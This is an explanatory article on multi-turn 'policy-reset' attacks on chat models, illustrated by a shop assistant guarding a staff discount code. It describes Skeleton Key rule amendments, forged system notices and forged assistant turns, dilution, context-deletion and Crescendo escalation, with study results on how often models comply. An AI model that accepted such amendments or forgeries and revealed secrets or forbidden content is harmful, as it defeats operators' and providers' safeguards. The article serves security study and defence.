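# Multi-turn policy-reset attacks on chat models

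## What a policy-reset attack is and where a model's rules are kept

A policy-reset attack is an attempt, over several turns of a conversation, to make a chat model treat its earlier rules as cancelled, replaced or absent. A chat model is a large language model trained to answer messages, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A turn is one user message and the model's reply. The rules come from the company that provides the model and from the operator, the business or developer that builds a product on it. Operators usually put their rules in a system prompt, a block of instructions that comes before the conversation and is normally hidden from the user.

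Researchers mostly discuss these attacks under two broader terms, jailbreak and prompt injection. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its rules forbid, and prompt injection is text that takes on the authority of a more trusted source. Microsoft's *Mitigating Skeleton Key, a new type of generative AI jailbreak technique* treats jailbreaks and direct prompt injection as the same thing, but *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) counts a jailbreak as prompt injection only if it impersonates a more privileged speaker.

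For example, an online shop's assistant might run on a chat model. The system prompt contains the staff discount code, because the assistant has to recognise the code when an employee types it in. The prompt also tells the assistant never to state the code. A customer wants the assistant to break that rule.

### How a chat works underneath

A language model continues a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide to a widely used software library, stresses that chat models do this too. The application stores the conversation as a list of messages, each with a role, a label identifying its source. A chat template joins the list into one token sequence and inserts control tokens, reserved markers that show the model where each message starts and stops and whose it is. In many formats the sequence ends with the marker that opens an assistant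 message, and the model's continuation is the reply. Without that last marker, Hugging Face warns, the model may continue the user's message instead of answering it.

Chat formats differ between models. Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B were built from the same base model but mark the speaker with different tokens. OpenAI trained its open gpt-oss models on a format called harmony, which has five roles, ranked from highest to lowest priority in a conflict as system, developer, user, assistant and tool. The operator's instructions go in the developer message, while the system message holds details such as the date and the reasoning effort. The template of Google's Gemma 2 has no system role, so the Gemma conversations in *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026), an experiment with three open models, ran without a system prompt. A shop that built its assistant on Gemma 2 would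 have to put its rule in a message with the same label as the customer's messages.

The model keeps no memory of its own between replies. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* describes the usual arrangement: the interface is stateless, so the developer sends the full history with every request. Anthropic also offers, in beta, threads that store the conversation on its side, and providers can cache the processed form of an unchanged beginning to save computing. Neither changes what the reply depends on. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MT-JailBench*, a benchmark for multi-turn attacks, write the reply at turn t as

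rₜ = M(qₜ | Hₜ₋₁)

where M is the model, qₜ the new message and Hₜ₋₁ all the earlier messages and replies. With the system prompt written out as s, this becomes rₜ = M(qₜ | s, Hₜ₋₁). M has no subscript. The model's weights, the numbers that training fixed, are the same at turn 100 as at turn 1, and whatever changes in the course of a chat changes in the text. By the shop assistant's tenth reply, the sequence contains the rule once, near the beginning, followed by ten customer messages and nine earlier replies.

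"Forgetting" is therefore a figure of speech for two different failures. In the first, s is lost or changed before the sequence reaches the model. In the second, s is present word for word, but other text has more influence on the output and the model's reply breaks the rule. The two look alike to the customer, but the shop has to fix them differently, because training can't help a model follow a rule that is not in its input.

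Text is also removed in ordinary use. OpenAI tells developers who use harmony to drop the model's earlier reasoning once it has given a final answer, and to keep it only during a tool call. The second request therefore repeats the first question and answer without the reasoning between them.

### Weights, context and filters

Some of a model's rules are stored in its weights. Safety training makes the model refuse certain requests, such as help with explosives, whatever the system prompt says. A user's messages change only the model's input, not its weights, but an attacker may still find a conversation in which the model does not refuse these requests.

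Other rules, mainly those in the system prompt, are in the context, which is all the text the model reads before it writes its next reply. The user's messages are part of the same context. In a normal chat product, the user cannot edit or delete the system prompt but can add any amount of text after it, including text about it.

Providers intend to let users change some of a model's rules. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rulebook for its models, separates root-level rules from defaults that users or developers may override. For example, according to OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, the model should refuse to help with a bomb whoever asks, but should generally go along with a user who wants it to make fun of them, even though a default discourages abuse. A model that rejected every rule change in mid-conversation would therefore be badly made. The model has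 to judge whether the person asking for a change has the authority to make it, and an attacker will try to make that unclear.

Filters are programs outside the model that check the user's message before the model gets it, or the reply before the user does. Microsoft recommends both, along with a carefully worded system prompt and a monitoring system that looks for patterns of abuse. The user cannot negotiate with a filter that only matches text, and nothing the chat model has agreed to changes how that filter works. A filter that is itself a language model is weaker. Microsoft argues that a separate AI system avoids the influence of malicious instructions, but an example in Willison (2022), *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, suggests otherwise: a prompt asked a model to judge whether an injection had taken place, the text under inspection told it to answer no, and it answered no. Using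 a separate model shields it from the first model's concessions but still exposes it to the attacker's text.

The layers can fail independently. In *Great, Now Write an Article About That*, Russinovich, Salem and Eldan (2024) tested their gradual-escalation attack, Crescendo, on ten tasks in Google's Gemini service with the Gemini Pro model. The attack worked on the model in all ten. In two of them, the service's output filter reacted to the reply, so the researchers called the model through an interface without the filter and confirmed that the model itself had complied.

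The shop's rule depends almost entirely on the context. Training may have given the model a general tendency to follow operators, but no provider has trained it to protect this code. The shop could add a filter of a few lines that blocks any reply containing the code. It would work no matter what the customer had talked the assistant into, as long as the code appeared in its plain form.

### Four routes to the discount code

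The customer can ask the assistant to amend its rule by adding a conditional exception, rather than demand that it drop the rule. If the assistant accepts, its acceptance stays in the conversation history as its own words, and a later request for the code seems to fall under the exception. Skeleton Key, which Microsoft described in 2024, is the best-known attack of this type.

When a customer types something that reads like a notice from the shop's management, the template wraps it in the user label like any other customer message. If the model went strictly by labels, the forged notice would carry no more weight than a polite request. Ye and colleagues argue that models go largely by how text sounds, and they call the result role confusion. The model also cannot treat a rule change as false merely because it comes late in a chat, since genuine changes can come late too. Anthropic's *Mid-conversation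 system messages* describes how an operator can add a system instruction partway through a chat. On models that support this, the added instruction has the same authority as the original system prompt.

In dilution, the conversation goes on for a long time about shoes, delivery dates and returns, and then the customer asks for the code without making any claim about the rule. The rule is still there, unaltered, but it may affect the next reply less strongly, an effect known as instruction drift.

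The last route is deletion. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once. When a conversation exceeds that limit, the application cuts old messages or replaces them with a summary, which developers call compaction. If the rule is lost in the process, the model no longer sees it, so a customer can try to remove the rule just by writing a great deal. A well-built application prevents this by keeping the system prompt out of the part that it cuts. Even where the rule can be deleted, the attack works only if the code remains. If the code was right beside the rule, both disappear together, but the code may survive because an employee typed it later in the same chat or because a summary included it and omitted the prohibition.

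In the formula, deletion removes s. The other three routes leave s unchanged and act through the history, H. An attacker can also combine routes. For example, a long conversation that ends in a forged notice uses two.

### What the attacker controls

Zhang and colleagues assume that the attacker, like the shop's customer, can only send text and read the replies. The attacker has no access to the weights, the output probabilities, the safety classifiers, the model's internal states or the system prompt.

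Even this attacker has some control over the history, because many chat products let users edit and resend a message. When a model refused a question in their manual tests, Russinovich and colleagues rewrote and resubmitted it, which removed the refusal from the conversation. If a product didn't allow editing, they started a new chat. Their automated version removed a refused question from the target's history and tried another, up to ten times in a run. Erasing a refusal helps the attacker because it would otherwise be part of the model's input for every later reply.

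An API user, who reaches the model through its programming interface, supplies the whole conversation history. Anthropic states that earlier assistant messages need not have come from Claude, so developers can write examples of the answers they want. An attacker can likewise submit a conversation in which the model has already agreed to everything. The API user also writes the system prompt, and some models accept a prefill, the opening words of a reply that the model then continues. Control of the system prompt mattered in Microsoft's tests of April and May 2024. GPT-4 resisted Skeleton Key when the request came in the user's message but complied when it came in a system message written by the user, which most products do not allow.

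Providers have begun to narrow this freedom. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes a signature on each block of a model's reasoning. When a developer sends a block back, the interface checks that the conversation before it is unchanged. If it has changed, the interface rejects the request by default, although the developer can choose to have the affected block dropped instead. The check applies by default to accounts created from 31 August 2026. It protects reasoning from reuse under altered instructions, but developers can still invent history, since Anthropic's guide continues to allow synthetic assistant messages.

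An API user cannot attack the shop's rule, because an account with the provider gives them an empty conversation without the shop's system prompt or code. They can attack only the provider's own rules, which are in the weights and the filters. The shop would have to worry only if its website kept the conversation history in the customer's browser and accepted whatever the browser sent back, because a customer with some technical skill could then rewrite the assistant's earlier replies.

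### Gradual escalation and single-message attacks

Crescendo also takes several turns, but its users never mention the rules. According to Russinovich and colleagues, it opens with a harmless general question near the forbidden subject, then builds on the model's own answers in small steps. They compare it to the foot-in-the-door technique, in which a person who has granted a small favour becomes more likely to grant a large one. In the shop example, a customer might ask about staff benefits, then about how shops usually make up discount codes, then for a realistic example.

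The earlier turns can make the model much more likely to comply. In one test on LLaMA-2 70b, a Meta model from 2023, the researchers tried to get a paragraph containing a swear word. They estimated compliance from the probability that the reply would begin with "Sure" instead of "I". For the final request, this estimate was 99.9% after two preparatory turns and 17.3% when the opening turn was left out. When they fed the model its own previous answer one sentence at a time, the probability of compliance rose, except where a sentence acknowledged that the word was controversial. This is one small case on an old model, but it suggests that a reminder of the rule in the model's own text has some protective effect.

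*A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) offers a possible explanation for why Crescendo works, based on measurements of the model's internal activity. After a full Crescendo conversation, the activity that accompanied the forbidden reply was closer to that for harmless text than to that for harmful text. The pattern was different when the model received only the final turn. On this account, the model does not represent the reply as a breach of its rules. A policy reset instead aims to make the model treat the rule as no longer applying, so the request itself can be blunt. Microsoft draws the same contrast, noting that after Skeleton Key succeeds, the user can ask directly for things that Crescendo has to approach indirectly.

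The distinction matters for interpreting results because most published measurements of multi-turn attacks concern gradual steering. Zhang and colleagues compare five attacks, including Crescendo and one based on the foot-in-the-door technique, and none of the five is defined by a change of rules. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026) describes a collection of 537 multi-turn jailbreaks written by people and sorted by tactic, from obfuscation and injection to plain direct requests. A success rate from such a collection combines resets with other tactics.

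Single-message attacks, which put everything into one prompt, overlap with policy resets when they use a forged notice, since the forgery needs no second turn. Ye and colleagues delivered their forgeries in a single message. An attacker can also send an amendment in one message, but needs a further turn to build on the model's recorded consent. Dilution and deletion depend on how much text has accumulated.

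### From "ignore previous instructions" to conversations

The early results concern models that their makers have long since replaced. In September 2022, Riley Goodside instructed OpenAI's GPT-3 to translate a text into French. The text contained an instruction to ignore the directions above it and output a taunt. The model output the taunt, and did so again after Goodside added a warning that the text might contain tricks. The next day, Willison named the problem prompt injection after SQL injection, an old attack in which a database runs data typed by a user as a command.

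Developers at that time built a GPT-3 prompt by joining their own instructions and the user's text, in that order, into one string with no roles. Willison wished for an interface with separate inputs for instructions and data, the remedy that works for databases, but added in April 2023 that this looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, with the current design of language models. Role labels now mark which text is which, but the template still joins everything into one sequence. Unlike a database driver, which enforces the separation, the model has to learn to follow the labels.

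Perez and Ribeiro (2022) measured how often such attacks work in *Ignore Previous Prompt*, published two months after Goodside's example. They tried short handwritten attacks on 35 application prompts. The attacks made a GPT-3 model print the attacker's text in 58.6% of cases and reveal its own instructions in 23.6%. Revealing instructions is closer to the discount code example, and a different wording of the same attack lowered that rate to 2.9%. This GPT-3 model was the most capable they tested and also the easiest to hijack, while the smallest model printed the attacker's text in 13.8% of cases.

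Multi-turn attacks drew wide attention in 2024, when Crescendo appeared in April and Microsoft described Skeleton Key soon after. By then the typical product was a chat with a trained model that had a system prompt, and simply telling the model to ignore what came before had become one tactic among many.

### Attack success rate

The standard measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts, or of targeted behaviours, for which the model breaks its rule within a stated budget of turns and retries. Counting attempts and counting behaviours can give very different results. Russinovich and colleagues ran their automated attack against GPT-4 ten times on each of 50 tasks. It succeeded in 56.2% of all runs, but it succeeded at least once on 49 of the 50 tasks, or 98.0%. The choice of count can also reverse a ranking. The same comparison included two rival attacks. One had the higher average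 success rate, 40.0% to 37.0%, but the other succeeded at least once on more tasks, 86.0% to 76.0%.

The relevant figure for the shop is the probability that at least one attack succeeds, because a customer who fails can open a new chat and a code needs to leak only once. If each conversation succeeds with probability p, and the conversations are independent, the probability that at least one of k conversations succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. If an assistant reveals the code in 5% of attacks, a customer who tries ten times has about a 40% chance of getting it.

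Someone also has to decide whether an attack succeeded. In most studies the judge is another language model, and Zhang and colleagues found that replacing the judge changed the measured rates substantially, even on the same replies. Limits on turns and retries had a similar effect, and some attacks lost much of their advantage when every attack had the same limits. The discount code is easier to score than most targets because a program can search the reply for it, but someone would still have to decide whether a reply that spells the code backwards counts.

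## Asking the model to amend its own rules

In June 2024, Microsoft described an attack it called Skeleton Key, which it had presented earlier at its Build conference as Master Key. The user asks the model to add a rule to its guidelines rather than drop them. A model that accepts the new rule answers every request, and puts a warning before anything that might be offensive, harmful or illegal instead of refusing to produce it.

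### The four stages

In Microsoft's published example, the user first asks for something forbidden, and the model declines. The user then proposes amending the model's rules and supports the proposal with a claim about who is asking and why. The model replies that it has updated its guidelines. After that, the user can ask for forbidden material without disguising the request.

In the shop, the customer asks for the staff discount code and the assistant says it can't share the code. The customer then suggests that the rule was written for ordinary shoppers, and that the assistant could make an exception for some other group as long as it adds a reminder about confidentiality. If the assistant agrees, the customer claims to belong to that group and asks again.

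The warning does little in this case because the code leaks even if a disclaimer comes with it, whereas a warning on dangerous instructions serves part of the purpose of the rule against giving them. The customer therefore depends on the exception to the rule. Microsoft describes Skeleton Key as overriding the intent of the system message, which is where the shop keeps its rule. But Microsoft's published test used requests for harmful or sensitive content, so it does not show how well an amendment works against an operator's own rule.

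The attacker can learn from the opening refusal which rule is in the way, but the refusal also stays in the conversation history, where it may make later attempts less likely to succeed. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, cites a study by Singhania and colleagues (2025) in which attack success fell from 54.7% to 6.6% when the model's first response was a refusal. That result is observational, and the requests that draw an early refusal may simply be harder to get the model to fulfil.

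In Jordan's own controlled experiment, nine models each refused a large request for a negative verdict on some class of institutions, then received a smaller version of the request. Anthropic's Opus 5 complied with the smaller request in 29.3% of trials when asked directly and in 65.8% after refusing the larger one. For Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, compliance fell from 24.7% to 1.7%. No model became significantly more compliant in tests on refusals taken from public benchmarks, which mostly concerned usable content such as instructions or computer code. A discount code is probably closer to usable content than to an opinion, so a customer would gain little by asking for half of it. However, Jordan did not test requests to amend a rule, which change the subject from the code to the rule.

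### Why an addition is easier to accept

An instruction to ignore all rules openly contradicts the system prompt and the model's safety training. A request to add a rule leaves the existing ones in place, so the model can seem to follow both old and new. It also resembles the changes users often ask for and are allowed to make, such as a different tone or format, or more caveats. A model that follows OpenAI's Model Spec should accept many such changes. A request to add warnings looks like one of them, but its effect is to cancel the refusals.

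Research on models' internal representations suggests a further reason. Jordan cites Zhao and colleagues (2025), who found that models encode refusal separately from their assessment of whether a request is harmful. An amendment might therefore suppress the refusal but leave the assessment intact, which the model then expresses as a warning. The replies in Microsoft's test did carry warnings, but the user had asked for them, so they are weak evidence of what happened inside the models.

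All of this is conjecture. To test it, someone would have to try the amendment and a blunt override on the same models and tasks, and Microsoft published no such comparison.

Getting a model to replace refusals with warnings is also most attractive to an attacker if the model's training centres on refusing. SC Media's *GPT-5 jailbreaks reported despite OpenAI's new safety-training method* describes how OpenAI trained GPT-5, released in August 2025, with a method it calls safe-completion instead of the refusal-based training it had used for o3. If the training penalises harmful content in the answer, putting a warning before that content should not help the attacker much. This prediction covers only one type of amendment, and several groups of researchers reportedly jailbroke GPT-5 anyway.

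### What the acknowledgement adds

When the model acknowledges the user's proposal, the conversation history then includes a statement, labeled as the assistant's, that the proposal is in force. Speakers in ordinary text tend to act on what they have just agreed to, so a model trained to continue text will plausibly do the same.

The acknowledgement could also be a symptom of compliance rather than a cause. The user's proposal stays in the context whether or not the model agrees to it, and a model that agrees might have complied anyway. Researchers could test this by running the same conversation twice, once with the acknowledgement and once with a neutral reply in its place, which would be easy through an interface that accepts invented assistant messages. Microsoft reported no such experiment, and none appears to have been published since.

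There is better evidence for the general idea that a model's earlier conduct affects its later replies. Meincke and colleagues (2026), whose study Jordan summarises, tested seven principles of persuasion in 126,000 conversations. The most effective was commitment, in which the model first complies with a milder request. A scripted earlier act of compliance raised GPT-5 mini's rate of non-refusal on objectionable requests from 32.7% to 65.8%. Because the researchers scripted that act, the model's own inclination did not determine what the history contained. However, the history showed the model complying once, not announcing a new policy.

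*Agent-to-Agent Synthetic Social Engineering on the Web* (2026) tests something closer to a promise, using AI agents. Every receiving agent first accepted a limited agreement. The other agent then proposed an action that exceeded the receiver's permissions, in two versions, one of which appealed to the earlier agreement. The receiving agent made an unauthorised request in 26 of 60 cases without the appeal and in 58 of 60 with it. In 32 of the 60 pairs, the agent made an unauthorised request only when the proposal included the appeal, and in no pair did it do so only when the appeal was absent.

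The agreement was in the history both times, so the difference measures the effect of bringing it up again, not the effect of the agreement itself. For the shop, this suggests that a customer who reminds the assistant of the exception it accepted would do better than one who just asks for the code. However, the experiment had one agent persuading another during a task, and there was no system prompt rule for the attacker to amend.

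Jordan also found that all nine models complied less with the real request, by 3.7 to 34.5 percentage points, after first answering a harmless factual question on the same topic. Cooperation therefore does not carry over from every earlier turn. Jordan's explanation is that a model continues "the policy its own previous turn asserted", so the effect depends on the content of the earlier reply. If so, an explicit statement that the guidelines have changed should have a strong effect. But Jordan inferred this explanation from the models' behaviour and did not test it directly.

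An acknowledgement might predict compliance without causing it. Similarly, Jordan found that the smaller request succeeded more often after refusals that ended with an offer already covering it (odds ratio 5.3), but the association disappeared once Jordan accounted for what the request asked for and whether the model had really refused the larger one.

### Microsoft's test and the GPT-4 exception

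In April and May 2024, Microsoft found that Skeleton Key worked on seven models: Meta's Llama 3 70B Instruct, Google's Gemini Pro, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, Mistral Large, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus and Cohere's Command R Plus. The tasks covered explosives, bioweapons, political content, self-harm, racism, drugs, graphic sex and violence. According to Microsoft, all seven complied fully and put the requested warning at the top of their responses.

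Microsoft did not publish how many prompts it used or how many attempts failed, so there is no attack success rate to compare with other attacks. But the same method worked across many subjects and on models from six companies. All seven models are now old, and Microsoft told the affected companies about the attack before publishing.

GPT-4 was the exception, accepting the amendment only when it came in a system message. The model seems to have given the amendment more authority because it was labelled as a system message. Microsoft concluded that separating system messages from user requests made it harder for attackers to override GPT-4's behaviour. This helps the shop, because its customers can't write system messages.

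But GPT-4 apparently set no limit on that authority. An operator should be able to change the assistant's name or tone, but not switch off the provider's ban on instructions for explosives. A model has to identify the speaker and also restrict what that speaker can change, and in this test GPT-4 did only the first.

A separate system role is also not enough unless the model has learned to give the roles different weight, which is the aim of instruction-hierarchy training. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o accepted system messages too, but both complied with an amendment from the user. GPT-4 resisted this attack but was not reliable in general. *Can LLMs Follow Simple Rules?* (2023), a benchmark of rule-following, found that putting rules in the system message helped only slightly. The strongest version of GPT-4 in that study failed 93 test cases, 18 of them from the basic set.

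### Tests on newer models

No published test on models from 2025 or 2026 appears to repeat the whole sequence and record whether the model acknowledges the amendment. Microsoft has added Skeleton Key to PyRIT, its toolkit for testing AI systems, so the tools for such a test exist. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers, 2026) comes closest, with a case study on Meta's Llama 4 Scout in which automated attacks succeeded 100% of the time with a framing named after Skeleton Key and 80% of the time with no added framing.

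Broader tests give some idea of how well a reusable attack would work today. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) calls a jailbreak universal if it succeeds on more than 75% of requests in at least one area of misuse. Skeleton Key, as Microsoft described it, would have easily qualified in 2024. The testers found no universal jailbreak for the latest Claude and GPT models at the time, or for the earlier Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, on the same project, they recombined attacks automatically and ran several hundred thousand prompts. Other models did worse, and the cost of finding a universal jailbreak varied more than a hundredfold.

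These results make it unlikely that a stock amendment still unlocks the best-defended models across a whole subject. They are weaker evidence about the shop, because an attack that worked half the time would miss the 75% threshold but still get the code within a few tries.

An attacker can also adapt the wording of an amendment to the conversation, and adaptable attacks do better than fixed ones. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) compared four kinds of attack and found that fixed templates succeeded least often, while an automated search that adjusted to the model's replies succeeded most often. Single-message persuasion succeeded in 0.42% of attempts on Claude Fable 5 but in 7.63% on its successor, Fable 5.1, so newer releases do not necessarily resist plausible reasons better. An amendment relies on such a reason, but the study did not test amendments separately.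 Cisco's multi-turn tests include a style called "Refusal Reframe", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Multi-Turn Attacks Expose Weaknesses in Open-Weight LLM Models*, but reframing a refused request need not involve changing the rules.

### How long an accepted amendment lasts

An amendment doesn't change the model's weights, so it ends with the conversation unless the product carries notes from one chat to the next. How long it lasts within a conversation is unknown. Microsoft writes that the model will comply with subsequent requests but doesn't say for how many turns, and no later measurement seems to exist.

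The closest evidence comes from jailbreaks that don't ask the model to amend its rules. In *Many-Turn Jailbreaking*, Yang, Xiao and colleagues (2025) attacked 15 models with altered or rewritten prompts, then asked further harmful questions in plain form. Questions that followed up on a harmful answer the model had just given succeeded 53% to 65% of the time on average, depending on the original attack. Questions on unrelated subjects succeeded 20% to 29% of the time, though rates varied widely between models, from at most 4% for Llama 2 7B to at least 65% for Zephyr, a lightly safeguarded open model.

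An accepted amendment is supposed to cover every subject, so the unrelated questions are the better comparison, and their results suggest that one successful attack often doesn't carry over to other subjects. But the two sets of figures are not strictly comparable, because the researchers asked the related questions only after a successful attack and asked the unrelated ones whether or not the attack had worked. In about 10% of cases on average, the first attack failed but the unrelated question succeeded, so some of the successes on unrelated questions did not depend on an earlier breach.

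Yang and colleagues extended the conversation to five turns on two Llama 2 models. Once a model had answered a second question, it usually went on answering. Success was around 80% at the third and fourth turns, and 67% and 78% at the fifth. *Harmful Prompt Laundering* (2025), a separate attack study, also found that after a first success, the second turn succeeded more than 75% of the time. Neither study covers a long conversation.

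An accepted amendment might lose its effect as more text follows it, or each compliant reply might reinforce it by adding another example to the history. A researcher could test this by varying the number of harmless turns between the acknowledgement and the first forbidden request. The answer matters most for attacks on a provider's safety rules, where the user may want a long series of answers, and less for the customer in the shop, who needs the exception to last for only one more reply.

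## Forged system notices and forged conversation history

Instead of asking the model to agree to a change in its rules, as in Skeleton Key, an attacker can use a forgery to pretend the change has already happened. In a forged system notice, the customer types a message that looks like an announcement from the shop or the model's provider, such as a claim that a new session has begun or that the policy on staff codes has changed. The attack works if the model gives this message the authority of a system message even though it is labeled as a user message.

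An attacker with API access can forge conversation history by submitting assistant replies the model never wrote. These replies carry the assistant label, and nothing in the model's input shows that the label is false. A model that followed labels perfectly would therefore accept every forged reply, even though it would resist every system notice typed into a user message.

### Role probes

Ye and colleagues attribute the success of typed forgeries to role confusion, and they built classifiers called role probes to measure it.

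For each token, every layer of a model produces a list of numbers called a hidden state. A role probe takes the hidden state from one layer and estimates the probability that the token belongs to each role: system, user, assistant, tool, or the model's own reasoning. The researchers call these probabilities Systemness, Userness and so on, with CoTness (from "chain of thought") for reasoning.

To train the probe, Ye and colleagues took 250 passages of web text and put each one inside the labels of all five roles in turn, which gave 1,250 training sequences per model. The words were the same under every label, so the probe could only learn how the label changed the hidden states of the text inside it. A probe trained on ordinary conversations would be useless for this purpose, because user messages have user labels and also sound like users, and the probe could learn either the label or the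 style. The researchers left out the label tokens and added filler where a chat format would have put one role later in the sequence than the others.

The researchers then ran a short conversation about growing tomatoes through gpt-oss-20b, the smaller of OpenAI's two open gpt-oss models. The model's reasoning had an average CoTness of 85% with the correct labels and 83% without any labels. When they put the whole conversation inside a user label, the reasoning still had a CoTness of 85% and a Userness of only 2%. The assistant's replies had an Assistantness of 92% under the same user label.

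The probe had learned only from labels but also responded to style, so labels and style must affect the hidden states in similar ways. Where they conflicted, style had the larger effect. The result also held on 200 real conversations and four open models. User-written text kept a Userness of 76% to 88% when relabelled as tool output, and assistant replies kept an Assistantness of 85% to 98%.

### From hidden states to behaviour

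A probe shows what information is in the hidden states, not whether the model acts on it. To link that information to behavior, Ye and colleagues put imitations of a model's reasoning into user messages and tool output, and models often acted on them as if they were their own. When another language model rewrote the imitations in ordinary prose, keeping the argument but removing the style, the attack's average success rate fell from 61% to 10%. On gpt-oss-20b, the CoTness of the forged text fell from 79% to 29%.

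The rewriting might also have made the argument less convincing, but this probably explains little of the drop, because forgeries with absurd justifications succeeded almost as often as those with plausible ones (60% versus 63%).

The researchers also asked an AI agent to summarise a web page that contained a hidden command to upload a file of fake passwords. They kept the command the same but surrounded it with 212 different pieces of text, including statements that the command came from the user. Over 1,000 trials, the agent obeyed 2% of the time when the command's Userness was in the lowest group and 70% of the time when it was in the highest.

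Userness predicted success even after the researchers controlled for the role that each text claimed. This control matters because texts that claim to come from the user might be better attacks for some other reason. The result makes role confusion a good explanation, but the trials changed the text around the command, not the hidden states directly, so some other effect of the wording could still be involved.

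### Does this apply to system notices?

These trials tested text that imitated reasoning or a user's request. A customer who types a forged notice already has a user's authority, so the attack depends on the model treating the notice as coming from the system.

System text may work differently, because its position seems to matter more than its style. Ye and colleagues removed the labels from 200 conversations, shuffled the turns and inserted a correctly labelled system prompt about 100 tokens in. That prompt had a Systemness of only 5%, while unlabelled text at the beginning came close to 100%. In the shop's chat, the shop's prompt comes first and the customer can't put anything before it. A genuine update from the shop halfway through the chat might also look no more like system text to the model than a forged one does.

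But this experiment used only gpt-oss-20b, and Ye and colleagues caution that training on system prompts varies greatly between models. In the gpt-oss format, the shop's rule would go in the developer message, a role the probes did not cover.

Systemness is somewhat related to behaviour. In 160 prompts where the system and user messages gave conflicting instructions, the ratio of Systemness to Userness predicted which instruction gpt-oss-20b would follow, with an AUC of 0.74, compared with 0.59 for prompt length alone. AUC measures how well a score separates two groups, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

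Gupta and Tembey (2026), of the security company Operant AI, measured the Systemness of text injected into documents in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*. Systemness separated successful attacks from harmless text with an AUC of 0.82 on a Qwen model and 0.80 on a Gemma model. For unsuccessful attacks, the AUCs were 0.63 and 0.76. Role confusion predicts a gap in this direction, but the gap on Gemma is small, and only some of the attacks imitated a higher authority. A measure of how far the model's attention had moved from its original task separated the successful attacks better, with AUCs of 0.95 and 0.89. Role confusion may therefore be only part of what makes an injection work.

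The most direct evidence on forged notices comes from an experiment on website chatbots. In *When AI Meets the Web*, Kaya, Landerer and colleagues (2025) sent messages claiming that the assistant's role or instructions had been updated, and varied the label on those messages. The table shows results for five OpenAI models, from GPT-4o mini to o4-mini, with a system prompt that told the assistant to stay within its role. Each model had ten tries for each combination of task and label.

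| What the attacker wanted | Labelled system | Labelled assistant | Labelled user |
|---|---|---|---|
| The text of the system prompt | 60% | 26% | 0% |
| Computer code, from a sales assistant | 62% | 22% | 0% |
| A false notification through a connected tool | 40% | 34% | 0% |

The three columns differ too much for style to have overridden labels completely. For these models, a typed notice was a poor substitute for a real system message. The comparison is imperfect because the user version combined the notice and the request in one message, while the other versions separated them. Kaya and colleagues also used only one text per task, chosen as the most effective of five, so an attacker who tried more might find a typed notice that works.

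The label mattered much less on Google's models. All three Gemini models misused the tool in every trial under this system prompt, even when the notice had a user label. But none of them revealed the system prompt in response to a user message, so the same model can follow a typed notice on one task but not on another. All of these models are from 2025 or earlier, and newer training sets for the instruction hierarchy, such as IH-Challenge, include impersonation tests.

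### Protecting the role markers

An attacker might also type the reserved markers that separate messages. If this worked, the customer's message would appear to end early and the rest would be labeled as a system message, which would fool even a model that followed labels perfectly.

Applications can prevent this when they turn text into tokens. Each reserved marker has its own number in the model's vocabulary. An application can insert those numbers itself and convert the user's text separately, so that a typed marker becomes several ordinary tokens. Alternatively, it can delete anything that looks like a marker from the user's text. If an application joins everything into one string before converting it, the software may be unable to tell a typed marker from a real one.

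Separating the channels can be very effective against some attacks. One example is completion-style injection, in which the attacker's text imitates a finished reply and then gives a new instruction. Separating the channels reduced this attack's success rate from 96% to 0% in a study by Chen and colleagues (2024), cited in *Detectable Epistemic Attack Layers* (Giovanny, Bayuningtyas and Mukharom, 2026).

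However, this protection covers only the exact markers of the model in use. The 212 texts in Ye and colleagues' agent trials included message headers from other models' chat formats and slightly altered versions of familiar ones. These were mostly ordinary text to gpt-oss-20b, but headers that named the user were still among the texts that produced the highest Userness. The application had kept control of the real markers, but the model had learned to respond to text that resembled them. Deleting look-alikes would help, but nobody can list every variant, and a plain sentence that claims to come from the user contains no marker to delete.

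The protection also doesn't help if the application lets the attacker choose the label, because the application then inserts a real marker and the attacker doesn't have to type one.

### Forged assistant turns

Microsoft's *Jailbreaking is (mostly) simpler than you think*, published in March 2025, describes an attack of this kind called the Context Compliance Attack. The attacker submits a conversation containing an invented assistant reply, which discusses a forbidden subject and offers to provide the restricted content. The attacker's next message accepts the offer. In the shop example, the forged history would show the assistant offering to read out the staff code, and the customer would only have to say yes.

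Russinovich and Salem (2025), in a paper with the same title, tested the attack on 11 tasks, with up to five attempts at each. Both Llama 3.1 models they tested completed all 11 tasks, OpenAI's o1 completed six, and the two Llama 2 models completed none. Most of the successes came on the first attempt. The results show that the attack is easy and works on many models, but the paper does not report how often the models would have complied without the forged reply. Some of the tasks, such as writing a rant full of swear words, are things a model might do anyway, so it is unclear how much the forgery adds.

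In the table above, OpenAI's models revealed the same system prompt in 26% of trials when the attacker's text had an assistant label and never when it had a user label. The assistant label alone seems to give text some authority. This is relevant to Skeleton Key, where the model's acknowledgement stays in the history, although the text in this experiment was an instruction, while the acknowledgement is a promise.

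One possible reason is that models rarely have reason to question their own earlier replies. *Trojan Horse Prompting* (2025) argues that safety training usually focuses on harmful user requests and does not teach a model to question messages labelled as its own. This trust is sensible in normal use, since a model that doubted everything it had said could not hold a conversation.

### Why interfaces accept forged history

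With a stateless interface, the provider has nothing to compare the submitted history with, and real and invented replies arrive in the same format. Anthropic tells developers to add each reply to the history unchanged, but a developer can submit edited visible text in the same way.

Microsoft says that providers chose the stateless design because it makes serving many users easier. Accepting replies the model did not write also lets customers supply example answers and move a conversation from one model to another. Rejecting all such replies would break a feature that many honest customers rely on.

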